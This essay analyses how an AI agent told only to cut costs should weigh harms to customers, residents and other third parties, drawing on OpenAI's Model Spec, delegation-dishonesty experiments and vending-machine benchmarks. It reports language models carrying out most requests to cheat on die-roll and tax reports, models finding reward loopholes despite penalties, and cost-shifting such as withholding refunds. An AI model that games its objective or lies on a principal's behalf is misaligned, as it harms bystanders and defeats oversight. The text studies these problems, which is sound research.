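The more plans an agent compares, the more it tends to underestimate the harm of the one it picks. Suppose every plan costs the shop the same and does €100 of harm, but the agent's estimate of the harm is equally likely to be €60 or €140. If the agent compares two plans and picks the one with the lower estimate, that estimate will average €80. With ten plans, the agent will almost always find one with an estimate of €60, though the actual harm is still €100. The agent can correct for this by making a fresh estimate of the chosen plan's harm before acting, because fresh estimates average €100.

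Some mistakes also repeat. An agent that misreads a page may place forty bad orders before anyone looks, whereas a clerk would place one. Darapaneni and colleagues define expected harm as the product of the probability of failure, exposure, the agent's authority to act and propagation (how far an error spreads before someone stops it), summed over every party the action reaches. Tracing the harm to its cause afterwards is hard because a supplier's web page, the model, its permissions and the review schedule may all have contributed.

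Giving third parties' costs more weight doesn't fix a poor estimate of them, because a multiplier can't add a harm that the score leaves out. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained models in simulated systems of rules and multiplied the penalties in the score by 0 to 20. With larger penalties, the model took longer to find its first loophole, but even at 20 times it still found most of the known ones.

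Defenders can fairly reply that ignoring the noise also puts a price on it, of zero. An estimate of €40 or €80 would be closer to €60 than zero is. This is a good reason to include rough figures, but it doesn't justify acting on them when the agent is guessing and the owner could easily check.

### Spending the principal's money

Defenders of the principal-only reading point out that an agent that gives third parties' costs a weight nobody approved is spending its principal's money without authority. This concern is stronger for agents that deal with other people directly. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes agents that phone restaurants and make appointments for consumers. These agents have to stay loyal to the consumer while talking to someone else they might also be inclined to help.

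An agent that gives other people's costs a weight of 1, the same as its principal's, has no reason to bargain with the van firm, because a discount only moves money from the firm to the principal and haggling takes time. Few people would hire an agent to buy for them if it didn't try to get a lower price.

An agent that counts everyone's costs should include losses that use something up, such as sleep, time or clean air, but not losses that are simply the other party's gain in a bargain. It would still haggle hard over the price of a van, but it would keep the van off the street at night if the noise harmed residents more than the trip saved its principal.

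The owner's consent resolves much of the remaining concern, and the owner can give it once, in advance, by choosing the weight. With a weight of 0.5, the agent may spend up to 50 cents to spare other people a euro of loss. Moving from plan C to plan B is well within that limit, since it costs the shop about 21 cents for each euro spared. Alamdari and colleagues similarly describe one of their coefficients as a budget for how much the agent will give up to keep an option open for others.

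If the principal gives third parties' costs a weight of 0, defenders of the all-costs reading can't appeal to consent and must argue from welfare or fairness instead. They are then arguing that the agent should disobey its principal, which requires a stronger case than a disagreement about what "cost" means.

### Counting a harm twice

Suppose the city introduces a €60 levy on night deliveries, set to match what the noise costs the residents. Plan B now costs the shop €960. An agent that adds the residents' €60 to this gets €1,020 and wrongly switches to plan A, which costs €1,000. The total cost of plan B is still €960, because the levy doesn't increase the noise and the city receives the €60 that the shop pays.

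The agent should add only the harm that the shop hasn't already paid for, which is the harm minus any charge that covers it. The total then stays the same whatever the size of the levy:

| Levy | The shop pays | Harm left to add | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €900 | €60 | €960 |
| €40 | €940 | €20 | €960 |
| €60 | €960 | €0 | €960 |
| €80 | €980 | −€20 | €960 |

The last row has a negative entry because the city collects €20 more than the residents lose. The residents don't necessarily get the money. If the city spends it elsewhere, they are no better off than before, and they may have a complaint about fairness even though the sum is right.

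The same mistake can happen without a tax. If the shop gives each customer €3 off for waiting at home all day, plan C's €300 is already in the shop's accounts as lost revenue, and adding it again would raise the total from €1,150 to €1,450. An agent might also count both the residents' lost sleep and the fall in the value of their homes, even though buyers pay less mainly because they expect to sleep badly there.

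To count third parties' costs correctly, the agent has to know what each charge is for. The price of diesel usually includes tax, but the tax may be meant to pay for roads, for the damage done by fumes or for schools. An agent that wrongly guesses whether the tax covers the fumes may add too much or too little for the damage they do.

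## The case for asking what the principal meant

On the intent reading, the words of an instruction are evidence of what the principal wants, and the agent has to weigh them along with everything else it knows. The shop's agent can tell from "minimise delivery cost" that the owner wants a smaller bill, but not whether the owner would make 100 customers wait at home all day to save €50. The agent should work out which plan the owner would choose after seeing all four, and ask if it isn't sure. The owner can then reject plan C without anyone having to put a price on a customer's day.

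### Why instructions leave so much out

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare an AI system's objective to a contract. Contracts have gaps because nobody can foresee every event and writing out terms takes time. When something happens that the contract doesn't cover, law and custom supply the missing term. For example, a worker paid for each box carried across a room will walk around a vase in the way, though the contract mentions only boxes, but a robot rewarded for each box may knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can use shared norms to fill gaps, as the worker does.

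On this account, the owner doesn't need to mention packaging, because everyone in town already expects shops to keep the street clean. Norms help less with plan C, because customers in some towns are used to waiting all day for a sofa, while those in others would be furious.

The philosopher Paul Grice explained why speakers leave such conditions unsaid. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he argued that people in a conversation assume they are cooperating, so they expect each other to say as much as the purpose requires and no more. If a motorist says "I am out of petrol" and a passer-by replies "There is a garage round the corner", the motorist concludes that the garage is probably open, since the reply would otherwise be useless. Grice called this kind of unstated conclusion an *implicature*. The owner leaves "without harming anyone" unsaid because any competent listener should infer it.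 If the owner added "and don't run anybody over", the drivers would wonder whether a recent incident had prompted the warning.

Speakers can also cancel an implicature. If the owner adds "and I don't mind if customers have to wait all day", the agent no longer has to guess whether the owner would object to long waits.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues turned a similar idea into a method for robots in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). The method treats a stated objective as evidence only about the situations its designer had in mind. Suppose a designer expects a robot to cross grass and dirt, and writes rewards for those two surfaces. If the robot then meets lava and takes the rewards literally, it treats the lava as harmless and drives through. But the designer could have written the same rewards whether or not they wanted the robot to avoid lava, so the rewards are no evidence about lava.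 A robot that takes this into account plans for the worse possibilities and goes around.

The method uses Bayes' rule:

P(*w* | *r*, *S*) ∝ P(*r* | *w*, *S*) × P(*w*)

Here *r* is the stated objective, *S* is the set of situations the author had in mind, and *w* is what the author actually values. The method assumes that authors tend to choose objectives that work well in *S*.

In the delivery example, *w* can be the weight the owner gives to other people's costs. Suppose the agent thinks the owner is equally likely to be indifferent (a weight of 0) or considerate (a weight of 0.5). If the owner was thinking only of rival quotes for plan A's daytime run, either kind would have written "minimise delivery cost", so the odds stay even. Now suppose the owner knew about plan C, and a considerate owner would have ruled it out in writing nine times in ten. An indifferent owner would always give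 the bare instruction, while a considerate one would give it only one time in ten, so the owner is 91% likely to be indifferent.

The method is too cautious. A robot that avoids everything its designer didn't mention will avoid a convenient new bridge as well as lava, and a delivery agent that did the same would pass up harmless savings. Asking is often better, because the owner can consider the unfamiliar plan and approve it.

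### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec, whose latest edition dates from 29 October 2026, publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the Model Spec's foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which requires models to understand what people value instead of simply following instructions literally. OpenAI accepts that its models don't yet fully behave this way. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

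Too much interpretation is also a mistake. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning about a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and substitutes its own judgement for the user's. Anthropic similarly asks Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". In one of OpenAI's examples, a user is about to send an angry email. The model can point out that the user may regret it, but shouldn't treat this prediction as a decision the user has already made. A delivery agent that predicts the owner will regret plan C should therefore describe the all-day wait before booking. If the owner still chooses plan C, the agent shouldn't quietly book plan B.

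The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out in detail how far an agent should go beyond its instructions. It tells models to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording, and to let the plausible goals and preferences of everyone with a stake, including third parties, guide their interpretation. Mowshowitz finds this edition similar in philosophy and practice to earlier ones.

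An agent must also stay within a scope of autonomy that it shares with the user. The scope covers which smaller goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it has to stop and ask. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compares this to a consultant working under an agreed scope of work. For a business trip to London, for example, the model proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit for finishing the bookings, then waits for the user to agree. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that, under the new edition, a model may not exceed these limits even when doing so would serve the user's interests.

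Within its scope, the agent should favour actions that are easy to reverse and disrupt users and non-users least. Mowshowitz notes a new rule that models shouldn't get round a restriction by delegating, so the shop's agent couldn't hire a van firm to dump the packaging.

OpenAI also limits what a model may do for other people on its own initiative. Under the 2025 edition, a model "should never take actions to directly try to benefit humanity unless explicitly instructed". If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model can suggest what to say, but it can't message the colleague itself. It also may not take it upon itself to enforce law or morality.

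### Where the provisions conflict

Plan B costs the shop €50 more than plan C and spares 100 customers a long wait. The agent can choose plan B under the provision on interpretation if the customers' annoyance suggests that the owner would want it to, but the bar on pursuing other goals rules out choosing it simply because it is better for the customers. Two agents could therefore book the same vans for these different reasons, and the owner couldn't tell from the invoice which one had acted properly.

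An agent's guess about what its principal meant is easier to check if the agent states it. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a user who wants help comparing job offers and has said before that predictable hours matter. The model may use that preference if it states the assumption and lets the user correct it. The delivery agent could likewise write, "I chose the more expensive vans because I assumed you wouldn't want customers waiting all day."

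The scope can conflict with the preference for less disruption. If the owner has set a limit of €850, plan C fits and plan B doesn't, even though plan C takes up far more of other people's time. To use plan B, the agent would have to ask for a higher limit. The 2025 edition suggests recording the scope in a form with fields for the tools the agent may use, the latest finishing time and the maximum cost, plus a space for other details. Its examples of acceptable side effects are time or money spent and data or access required. An owner who filled in that form would limit the shop's spending, but would limit the effects on customers only if they thought to add that themselves.

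Authority is another source of conflict. OpenAI ranks its rules by who can override them. Nobody can override a root-level rule in a conversation, users can explicitly override a user-level rule, and even a hint can override a guideline. Controlling side effects was a root-level rule in the 2025 edition but is a user-level rule in the new one. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus thought it made no practical difference because users could already authorise side effects.

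The shop's owner can therefore waive the preference for less disruption, but "minimise delivery cost" isn't an explicit waiver, so an agent should still lean towards the plan that disrupts fewer people. That leaves open whether the customers' day is worth €50 of the owner's money, which depends on the owner's priorities.

OpenAI gives an easier example of cost-cutting. A user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 flight-change fee waived by any means, but customer service makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. Even "by any means" doesn't authorise shifting the $150 onto the airline by fraud. According to Clubic, the model may not invent a death in the family, and must admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

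Mowshowitz complains that several rules already settle many of the new examples, so they teach little about difficult cases. That objection applies here, since OpenAI's honesty requirement would rule out the lie whatever the user wanted. Suppose instead that the agent could phone the airline twenty times until a tired employee gave in. It would save the user $150 without lying, but the airline's staff would lose several hours. A user who only wanted the fee back might or might not approve.

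OpenAI's Model Spec relies on more than intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and that care includes paying attention to the circumstances of the people affected. Under these values, the agent owes the airline's staff some consideration even if the user is indifferent to them.

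### Costs that come back to the principal

The intent reading is easiest to defend when the costs an agent shifts return to its principal. Suppose a satisfied customer brings the shop €40 of profit in later orders. Plan C saves €50 compared with plan B, but if the wait drives away two extra customers, the shop loses €80. Plan C saves €150 compared with plan A, but losing four extra customers would cost €160. In either case, an agent that looks only at this week's delivery bill has failed by the owner's own standard. The owner may not notice for a long time, because the saving shows up on Friday and the missing orders are spread over several years.

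Costs that an agent shifts onto another team in the same company return to the company even more directly. Suppose a software team tells its agent to cut development costs. Each change used to take €50 of the team's time to write and €30 of another team's time to review. The agent cuts the writing cost to €10, but its changes come without explanations or tests, so reviewing each one now costs €80.

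| Cost per change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | €50 | €10 |
| Reviewing | €30 | €80 |
| Whole company | €80 | €90 |

Over 1,000 changes, the software team reports saving €40,000, but the company is €10,000 worse off. Nobody running the company would knowingly have asked for this. The reviewers in Rahman and colleagues' survey described much the same burden.

The team's manager may still be happy with the change, especially if a bonus depends on the team's budget. But the manager is spending the company's money on the company's behalf, and the instruction makes sense only as part of that job. OpenAI tells its models to resolve ambiguities by considering what the higher authority and the overall purpose imply, which favours the company here. The agent should show the manager the reviewers' hours next to the team's saving. The company could also charge the team for review time.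 The change would then raise the team's own bill from €80 to €90, so even a literal reading of the instruction would count against it.

A defender of the principal-only reading can accept all of this and reply that the agent should count every cost the principal will eventually bear, not just the delivery bill. So the easy case shows that the instruction shouldn't be read literally, but it doesn't show that anyone else's costs matter. It also depends on the costs coming back to the principal. A customer who buys one sofa in fifteen years has little business to take elsewhere, the only furniture shop in town can annoy customers without losing them, and the residents woken by plan B may never have bought anything from the shop.

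The intent reading protects third parties more when the owner, like Hart and Zingales's shareholders, cares about more than money. An owner who grew up on the street where the vans would run may want the residents to be able to sleep even if none of them ever buys a chair, and the agent can learn this by asking.

### A principal who would rather not say

Suppose the owner would be glad to make customers wait all day without warning, but doesn't want to be the one who decided it. So the owner writes, "Minimise delivery cost. I'll leave the details to you." Experiments on vague delegation suggest that some principals behave like this.

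An agent that understands this owner well will choose plan C, or plan D if the owner also wouldn't mind the packaging in the street. The agent's skill at reading intentions leaves the customers and the city worse off, because a less perceptive agent might have missed the hint and booked plan B. Asking what the principal meant protects third parties only as far as the principal cares about them or stands to lose by harming them, and neither is true of this owner.

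Grice's account explains how the hint works. The owner relies on the agent to draw a conclusion that the owner never stated, and so can later deny having meant it. According to tradition, King Henry II asked whether nobody would rid him of a troublesome priest, and four knights then killed Thomas Becket. The knights may have understood the king correctly, but few people would say that this excused them.

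Defenders of the intent reading can reply that a wish counts only if the principal would endorse it openly, so the agent should ask, "Shall I make customers wait all day without telling them first?" An owner who won't say yes hasn't authorised plan C. OpenAI's ranking of rules supports this reply, since only an explicit instruction can set aside a user-level rule, and a hint isn't explicit. Asking also prevents the owner from later denying knowledge of the plan. But if the owner answers "yes, do it", the instruction is clear, and the intent reading gives the agent no reason to protect the customers. The owner might also tell the agent to stop asking questions.

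The agent could instead presume that its principal is decent. The 2025 edition tells models to assume that users resemble an average, reasonable person, with a weak preference for kindness and for the general flourishing of humanity. This helps when the agent knows little about its principal, but much less once it has good evidence that the principal isn't kind. OpenAI also treats the assumption as a default that mustn't override instructions from a higher authority, even implicit ones. Mowshowitz lists kindness among the things the 2026 revision removed.

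Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's comparison with contracts gives a better answer. Courts usually ask what a reasonable person would take a contract to mean, so one party's secret wish doesn't fill a gap in it. A reasonable person wouldn't read "minimise delivery cost" as permission to leave rubbish in the street, whatever the owner hoped. On this version of the view, the agent follows the meaning other people would recognise in the instruction.

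This protects the city when an owner only hints at plan C, but it changes the intent reading considerably, because the agent now follows shared norms when they differ from what the principal really wants. An owner can also still get plan C by asking for it outright, since the parties to a contract can replace many customary terms with their own.

The remaining option is to accept that some limits have to come from outside the principal's intentions, as OpenAI also does. Users can't override the 2025 edition's requirement to comply with applicable law, so plan D is ruled out even for an owner who asks for it directly. That seems right. The principal's intentions are a good guide to choosing among plans the principal is entitled to choose, but not to which plans those are. In the hard case, third parties depend on the law and their rights, as they do under the bounded reading. Asking adds only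 that the principal has to take responsibility for whatever those limits allow.

### When to ask

Questions take up the principal's time, and an owner who had to approve every van might as well do the job without an agent. A simple rule is to ask when

*c* < *p* × *H*

where *c* is the cost of interrupting the principal, *p* is the chance that the agent's best guess about the principal's wishes is wrong, and *H* is the harm that a wrong guess would do.

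Suppose the agent guesses that the owner would accept plan C, but there is a 10% chance that the owner would have preferred plan B. If the guess is wrong, complaints and lost trade will leave the owner €40 worse off even after the €50 saving. The expected harm is 0.1 × €40 = €4. Answering a question takes €5 worth of the owner's time, so the agent should go ahead without asking.

That calculation counts only harm to the owner. Plan C also costs other people a net €240 more than plan B. Including this makes *H* €280 and the expected harm €28, so the agent should ask. OpenAI tells agents that are unsure of a user's goals to minimise the possible irreversible costs of a misunderstanding, and doesn't limit those to costs the user bears.

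Even people who reject the all-costs reading have a good reason to count harm to everyone here. An agent that books plan B on its own authority spends €50 of the owner's money on strangers, whereas asking first takes €5 worth of the owner's time and leaves the decision to them.

However, the rule accounts only for the risk of guessing wrong. If the agent is certain that the owner wants plan C, *p* is zero and the rule never requires the agent to ask, however much the customers could lose. When the owner would rather not say, the agent already knows the answer and asks so that the owner has to state it.

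One question can also cover many decisions. If the shop makes the same delivery run every week and nobody corrects a wrong guess, an expected harm of €4 a week comes to €208 over a year. Asking once at the start costs €5, so it is worthwhile even counting only the owner's harm. This is a reason to agree on a scope before the work begins.

Too many questions make each one less useful. OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions may train them to approve everything automatically. If the owner reads only half the questions before clicking yes, each question prevents about half as many mistakes, so the agent should compare *c* with half of *p* × *H*. Clubic gives the example of a user who has told ChatGPT to stop them ordering sweets on impulse. When the user asks for a chocolate fondant, the model checks once and orders it if they confirm. When they order cupcakes for their child's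 class, it doesn't ask, because that plainly isn't an impulse order.

An agent can sometimes reduce the harm of a wrong guess instead of asking first. When a user wants to clear out old promotional emails, OpenAI suggests the model offer to archive them, so the user can recover anything important. A customer's wasted day is harder to undo, but the delivery agent could use plan C for ten orders, tell the owner how long those customers waited, and hold the other ninety until the owner replied. A wrong guess would then cost the customers about €30 instead of €300.

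## What people want when they hand over a money goal

An agent can do what its principal would want only if the principal has a wish the agent can discover. Defenders of the intent reading tend to imagine an owner who would be sorry to hear that customers had waited at home all day. But an owner might instead enjoy the saving and be glad that nobody had mentioned the customers. Behavioural experiments suggest that many people could react either way, depending on how openly they have to choose.

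### Asking a machine to cheat

The most direct evidence comes from *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025). In its first experiment, 597 Americans saw the same ten rolls of a die. They earned one cent for each point they reported, so honest reports paid 35 cents and reporting ten sixes paid 60. One group reported the rolls themselves, while everyone else had to instruct a simple program to do it for them. Some wrote a rule for each possible roll, such as "if the die shows 1, report 6". Others chose a set of example reports to train the program on, in which the reports were either honest, sometimes inflated or always six. The rest gave the program a goal by setting a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

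In a second experiment with 801 people, 596 could choose whether to delegate. About half delegated, whichever kind of instruction was available, and they were honest at about the same rates as people who had no choice. The last row of the table comes from a later experiment, in which 390 people wrote instructions in plain language.

| How people reported the rolls | Share honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
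| By writing a rule for each roll | about 75% |
| By choosing training examples | about 50% |
| By setting a goal on a dial | about 15% |
| By writing plain-language instructions | about 75% |

Köbis and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random, so each group should have had a similar mix of people. The gap between 75% and 15% therefore implies that roughly 60 people in 100, if not more, would have cheated with the dial but not by writing rules. If most people had a settled wish to be honest or to make money, the type of instruction would have mattered far less.

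The 15% figure treats any setting short of full accuracy as cheating, so a participant who moved the dial one notch counts the same as one who chose maximum profit. The pattern still held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead, and when they changed the labels on the dial. More importantly, the program could raise the profit only by lying, whereas in ordinary business a delivery agent can save money by planning a shorter route. An owner who asks for low costs therefore reveals much less about their willingness to cheat than a participant who turned the dial towards profit.

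### Why a vague goal makes it easier

Köbis and colleagues explain the results by the discomfort people feel when cheating makes them look dishonest to themselves or to others. Writing the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" requires a person to spell out the lie, whereas turning a dial towards profit lets them leave the lie to the program.

Suppose a participant would feel 40 cents' worth of shame at writing the false rules, but only 10 cents' worth at turning the dial. Full cheating gains her 25 cents, so she stays honest with the rules and cheats with the dial, although the false reports would be the same. This explanation fits the results well, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers also asked participants about guilt and responsibility, and the answers showed no clear pattern. They also hadn't predicted that honesty would fall from 95% to 75% when people delegated by explicit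 rules, which make it hard to deny an intent to cheat.

Most people weren't vague, though plain language allowed it. The people who wrote the instructions said about a quarter of them asked for some cheating. Independent readers put the figure at 40%, mainly because they saw requests for partial cheating in 25% of the instructions, while the writers reported them in 10%. Some of the difference probably comes from hints. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the agent to do what it thought was right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". An owner who asks for low delivery costs and leaves the details to the agent may be hinting in the same way, or may just be busy.

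"Minimise delivery cost" sets only a goal, as the dial does, but it does so in plain language, like the written instructions. The experiments don't show which it resembles more.

### Who carries out the request

Vague instructions do less harm when the agent can refuse. Köbis and colleagues passed the written instructions to 975 people and to language models. The human agents could earn 5 cents for each report that matched what the principal had hoped for, so refusing cost them money. Even so, they carried out only about 40% of the requests for full cheating, while the models carried out about 95%.

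The researchers then tested warnings. A general reminder about fairness and integrity left cheating as the most common response in GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Only a flat ban on misreporting the die, placed at the end of the principal's own message, made honesty the most common response in all three. These models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The human figures are less likely to go out of date, and they show that a principal who delegates to people meets some resistance. For example, a dispatcher may object when an owner hints that customers can wait.

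Cheating on a die roll takes only a few cents from a research budget, so Köbis and colleagues repeated the study with a task in which cheating would take money from a charity. They had 695 people earn money by sorting odd and even numbers, then tell an agent how much of it to declare. A 35% tax on declared income went to the Red Cross, which the participants generally supported (5.7 on a seven-point scale). Participants reported that 78% of their instructions asked the agent to declare everything. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human agent to declare 85.0%. Under the instructions to machines, the Red Cross would have received about $2.90 for every $10 earned, instead of the $3.50 due.

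The share of honest instructions is close to the 75% in the die-roll study, but the tasks differ too much to show whether the charity's loss deterred anyone from dishonesty. When principals wanted to declare nothing, human agents obeyed 26% of the time and models 61%. Each group declared the full income 35% of the time. Human agents compromised by declaring part of it in 39% of cases, compared with 4% for models.

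### Paying more to spare a bystander

In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) set up a laboratory market where firms could make a product cheaply, which cost a third party money, or pay more to reduce that harm. In Switzerland, many firms and consumers persistently preferred the less harmful product, which sold at a higher price. Neither stronger competition between sellers nor giving consumers less information generally removed this preference.

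In the same experiments, consumers showed less concern for the third party in the market than people did when making a comparable choice on their own. When Bartling and colleagues ran the market in China, the harmful product was considerably more common than in Switzerland, although people in the two countries showed similar concern for others outside the market. An agent therefore can't safely infer how an owner runs a shop from how kind the owner is at home.

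In *On the scope of externalities in experimental markets*, Bartling, Valero and Weber (2019) tested whether people find harm easier to ignore when it is spread thinly, as in Plan C, which costs each of 100 customers only €3. Behaviour differed only slightly between markets in which one person bore the whole loss and markets that spread it over many. FORRT's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, an entry in a database of replications, counts the experiment as a successful replication of the 2015 result. In another experiment, Bartling, Valero and Weber gave consumers higher incomes, and the share of socially responsible purchases rose. A shop close to bankruptcy may thus want a different plan than it would in a good year, even if it gives the agent the same instruction.

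The buyers in these markets chose between products themselves, without an agent, so they were much like an owner who has seen all four delivery plans. The participants with the dial were more like an owner who has seen none, so the two sets of results are compatible. Both also fit Hart and Zingales's assumption that people count harm to others only when they feel responsible for the decision.

### Do people want to hand over the decision?

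Most principals aren't keen to delegate, which suggests that they don't generally welcome being spared the decision. In the die-roll and tax studies, 74% of participants, including most of those who had cheated, said they would rather do the task themselves in future. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports a negotiation experiment in which people could have an AI system advise them or negotiate for them. The system that negotiated for them produced the largest gains, but only 19% preferred it, while 44% preferred the adviser.

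This is evidence against the idea that people seek out an agent to avoid blame. It isn't strong evidence of goodwill, because people may want control for other reasons. In the negotiation experiment, participants didn't learn from the instructions how well the AI performed, so some may have doubted its ability.

Principals can also delegate wrongdoing by choosing an agent that is likely to do it. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let participants pick an agent after seeing its past reports of die rolls. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. An owner who compares delivery agents by last month's bills could similarly pick one that shifts costs onto others, without learning why it was cheaper.

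### The wording of a rule and its purpose

Other experiments have tested how people apply a rule when its wording conflicts with its purpose. Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, told 272 volunteers about a restaurant that banned dogs after one had jumped about and barked at customers. The volunteers then judged whether various visitors had broken the rule.

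| What the customer brought | Said it broke the rule | How much it bothered others (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaved dog | 96% | 4.9 |
| Quiet dog | 90% | 2.6 |
| Guide dog | 48% | 2.5 |
| Robot dog | 27% | 4.6 |
| Cat | 23% | 3.8 |

Both wording and purpose affected the answers, but wording had a larger effect. With other ratings held constant, each extra point on the "was a dog" scale doubled the odds that a volunteer saw a violation, while each extra point for bothering customers raised those odds by about half.

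Volunteers rated the guide dog as much a dog as the quiet one and no more of a nuisance, yet only about half as many thought it broke the rule as thought the quiet dog did. The rule's wording and stated purpose don't explain the difference. The volunteers may have felt that a person who needs a guide dog isn't doing anything wrong. Later experiments by Struchiner and colleagues support this, finding that quick judgements depended more on how blameworthy the person seemed. People seem willing to read an unwritten exception into a rule for someone with a good claim to one.

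Wording also dominated in a much larger project with 5,794 participants in 15 countries, described in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, 2022). Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023) gives one of the project's examples, a law meant to prevent accidents by punishing any driver whose breath shows a trace of alcohol. A driver who has used mouthwash breaks only the law's wording, and one who has taken ecstasy defeats only its purpose. Legal experts relied on wording more than other people did. So did players who earned money by giving the same answer as a partner they couldn't talk to, presumably because the words were the one thing both could see.

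If an owner, an agent and an accountant have to agree on what an instruction allows without discussing it, that is a reason to read it literally. But this argument assumes that owners express themselves equally well. In *Agentic interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had people write instructions for agents that bargained on their behalf, and found that the instructions varied widely in how well they made the agents pursue the writers' aims. Two owners who care equally about their customers may therefore write instructions that lead to different plans.

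### How language models read rules

Language models also weigh both a rule's wording and its purpose. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) tested 13 of them, and the August 2026 version includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The rules were about dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park, shoes indoors and shooting wild animals. To check that models weren't repeating answers from their training data, the researchers wrote new stories that weren't online when the first four models were trained, and gave them to both the models and 115 people. The models' judgements closely followed the human ones on both old and new stories. People relied a little less on wording in the new stories, and so did the models.

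Models differ from people in two ways that matter for an agent interpreting instructions. People who have to wait before answering rely more on a rule's wording. Claude Sonnet 5 relied on it slightly less when it had more room to reason, and most of the other models hardly changed. The models' answers also varied less than people's, so one model working for thousands of shops may settle a hard case the same way in nearly all of them, even where human dispatchers would disagree.

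A model may also apply a rule less strictly when it has many others to consider. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) had models judge the same conduct against a single rule from *OpenAI's Model Spec* and then against the full set of dozens. Depending on the model, verdicts changed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, almost always becoming more lenient. The affected rules include those on respecting the letter and spirit of instructions and on staying within an agreed scope. If an owner adds "don't inconvenience customers" to a long list of instructions, the agent may protect customers less than the owner expects.

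None of these experiments tests an instruction to cut costs, and no other experiment appears to either. This matters because a rule such as the ban on dogs forbids something for other people's benefit, while a cost rule tells the agent to pursue something, usually for the principal's own benefit. An agent that looks for the purpose of "minimise delivery cost" will probably conclude that the purpose is to increase the shop's profits. It may then avoid annoying regular customers, but that purpose gives it no reason to avoid disturbing the residents' sleep.

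### What the evidence adds to each reading

The laboratory markets support an agent presuming that its principal has some concern for others when it knows nothing else about them, but they don't show that people care about others as much as themselves. A buyer who pays €1 more to spare a stranger a €4 loss gives the stranger's money a weight of at least 0.25. That exceeds the weight of about 0.21 needed to prefer plan B to plan C, but is far from the weight of 1 that the pure all-costs reading requires. So this evidence supports the intent reading more than the all-costs reading.

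The die-roll experiments also support the intent reading, but only if the agent asks. A question such as "Shall I make 100 customers wait all day to save you €50?" moves the owner from something like setting the dial to something like writing the rules, where far more people were honest. Nobody in these studies tested such a question, and about a quarter of participants cheated even when they had to write the rules out. An agent that infers its principal's wishes without asking has a harder problem, because the same person may want one thing when giving explicit instructions and another when giving vague ones.

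That instability is the best empirical argument for the bounded reading. If customers' protection depends on the principal's wishes, it can disappear when the interface changes from a form to a dial. A limit that applies whatever the principal wants avoids this problem, though the experiments with warnings suggest that developers need to make it specific. The limit also can't depend on which agent the principal chooses, because so many people picked the dishonest one.

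The instruction "minimise delivery cost" doesn't specify which means are acceptable, so its wording can't authorise plan D, even though people give most weight to a rule's wording. Defenders of the principal-only reading can also point out that most participants with a dial chose at least some profit over accuracy. But those choices are weak authority, since most people wouldn't ask for the same thing when they had to write it down.

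## What current agents do when told only to make or save money

An owner who asks an agent only to keep costs low leaves it to decide which methods are acceptable. Researchers can observe these decisions by giving a model a business, a financial target and few other instructions. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, has done this in detail by having language models run vending machines.

### A year in the vending business

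Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The model finds wholesalers, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. The site costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or switch the goods, others go out of business, and unhappy customers write to demand refunds.

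A model's score is its bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs, and the model is told that nothing else counts. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds that the instructions tell the model to do "whatever it takes" to maximise that balance. The research group Epoch AI cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times the best model's average. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another, but each is scored separately.

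The bank balance is the only record of costs here, so a customer's loss appears in it only if the model pays a refund. The instructions also say that the company will provide no help or support, so the model can guess what its principal would accept but can't ask. The results therefore can't show whether it would have asked if it could.

### Refunds, cartels and false quotes

Suppose a customer pays $3.50 for a snack that turns out to be stale. If the business's agent ignores the complaint instead of paying a refund, the customer bears a loss that the business would otherwise have borne. Withholding the refund is therefore cost-shifting in the strict sense.

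Refusing refunds hardly changes the total cost at first, apart from the time customers spend complaining, but it removes the agent's reason to prevent the fault. If checking the stock cost $1 for each stale snack it caught, an agent that paid refunds would save $2.50 by checking, while one that paid none would lose $1.

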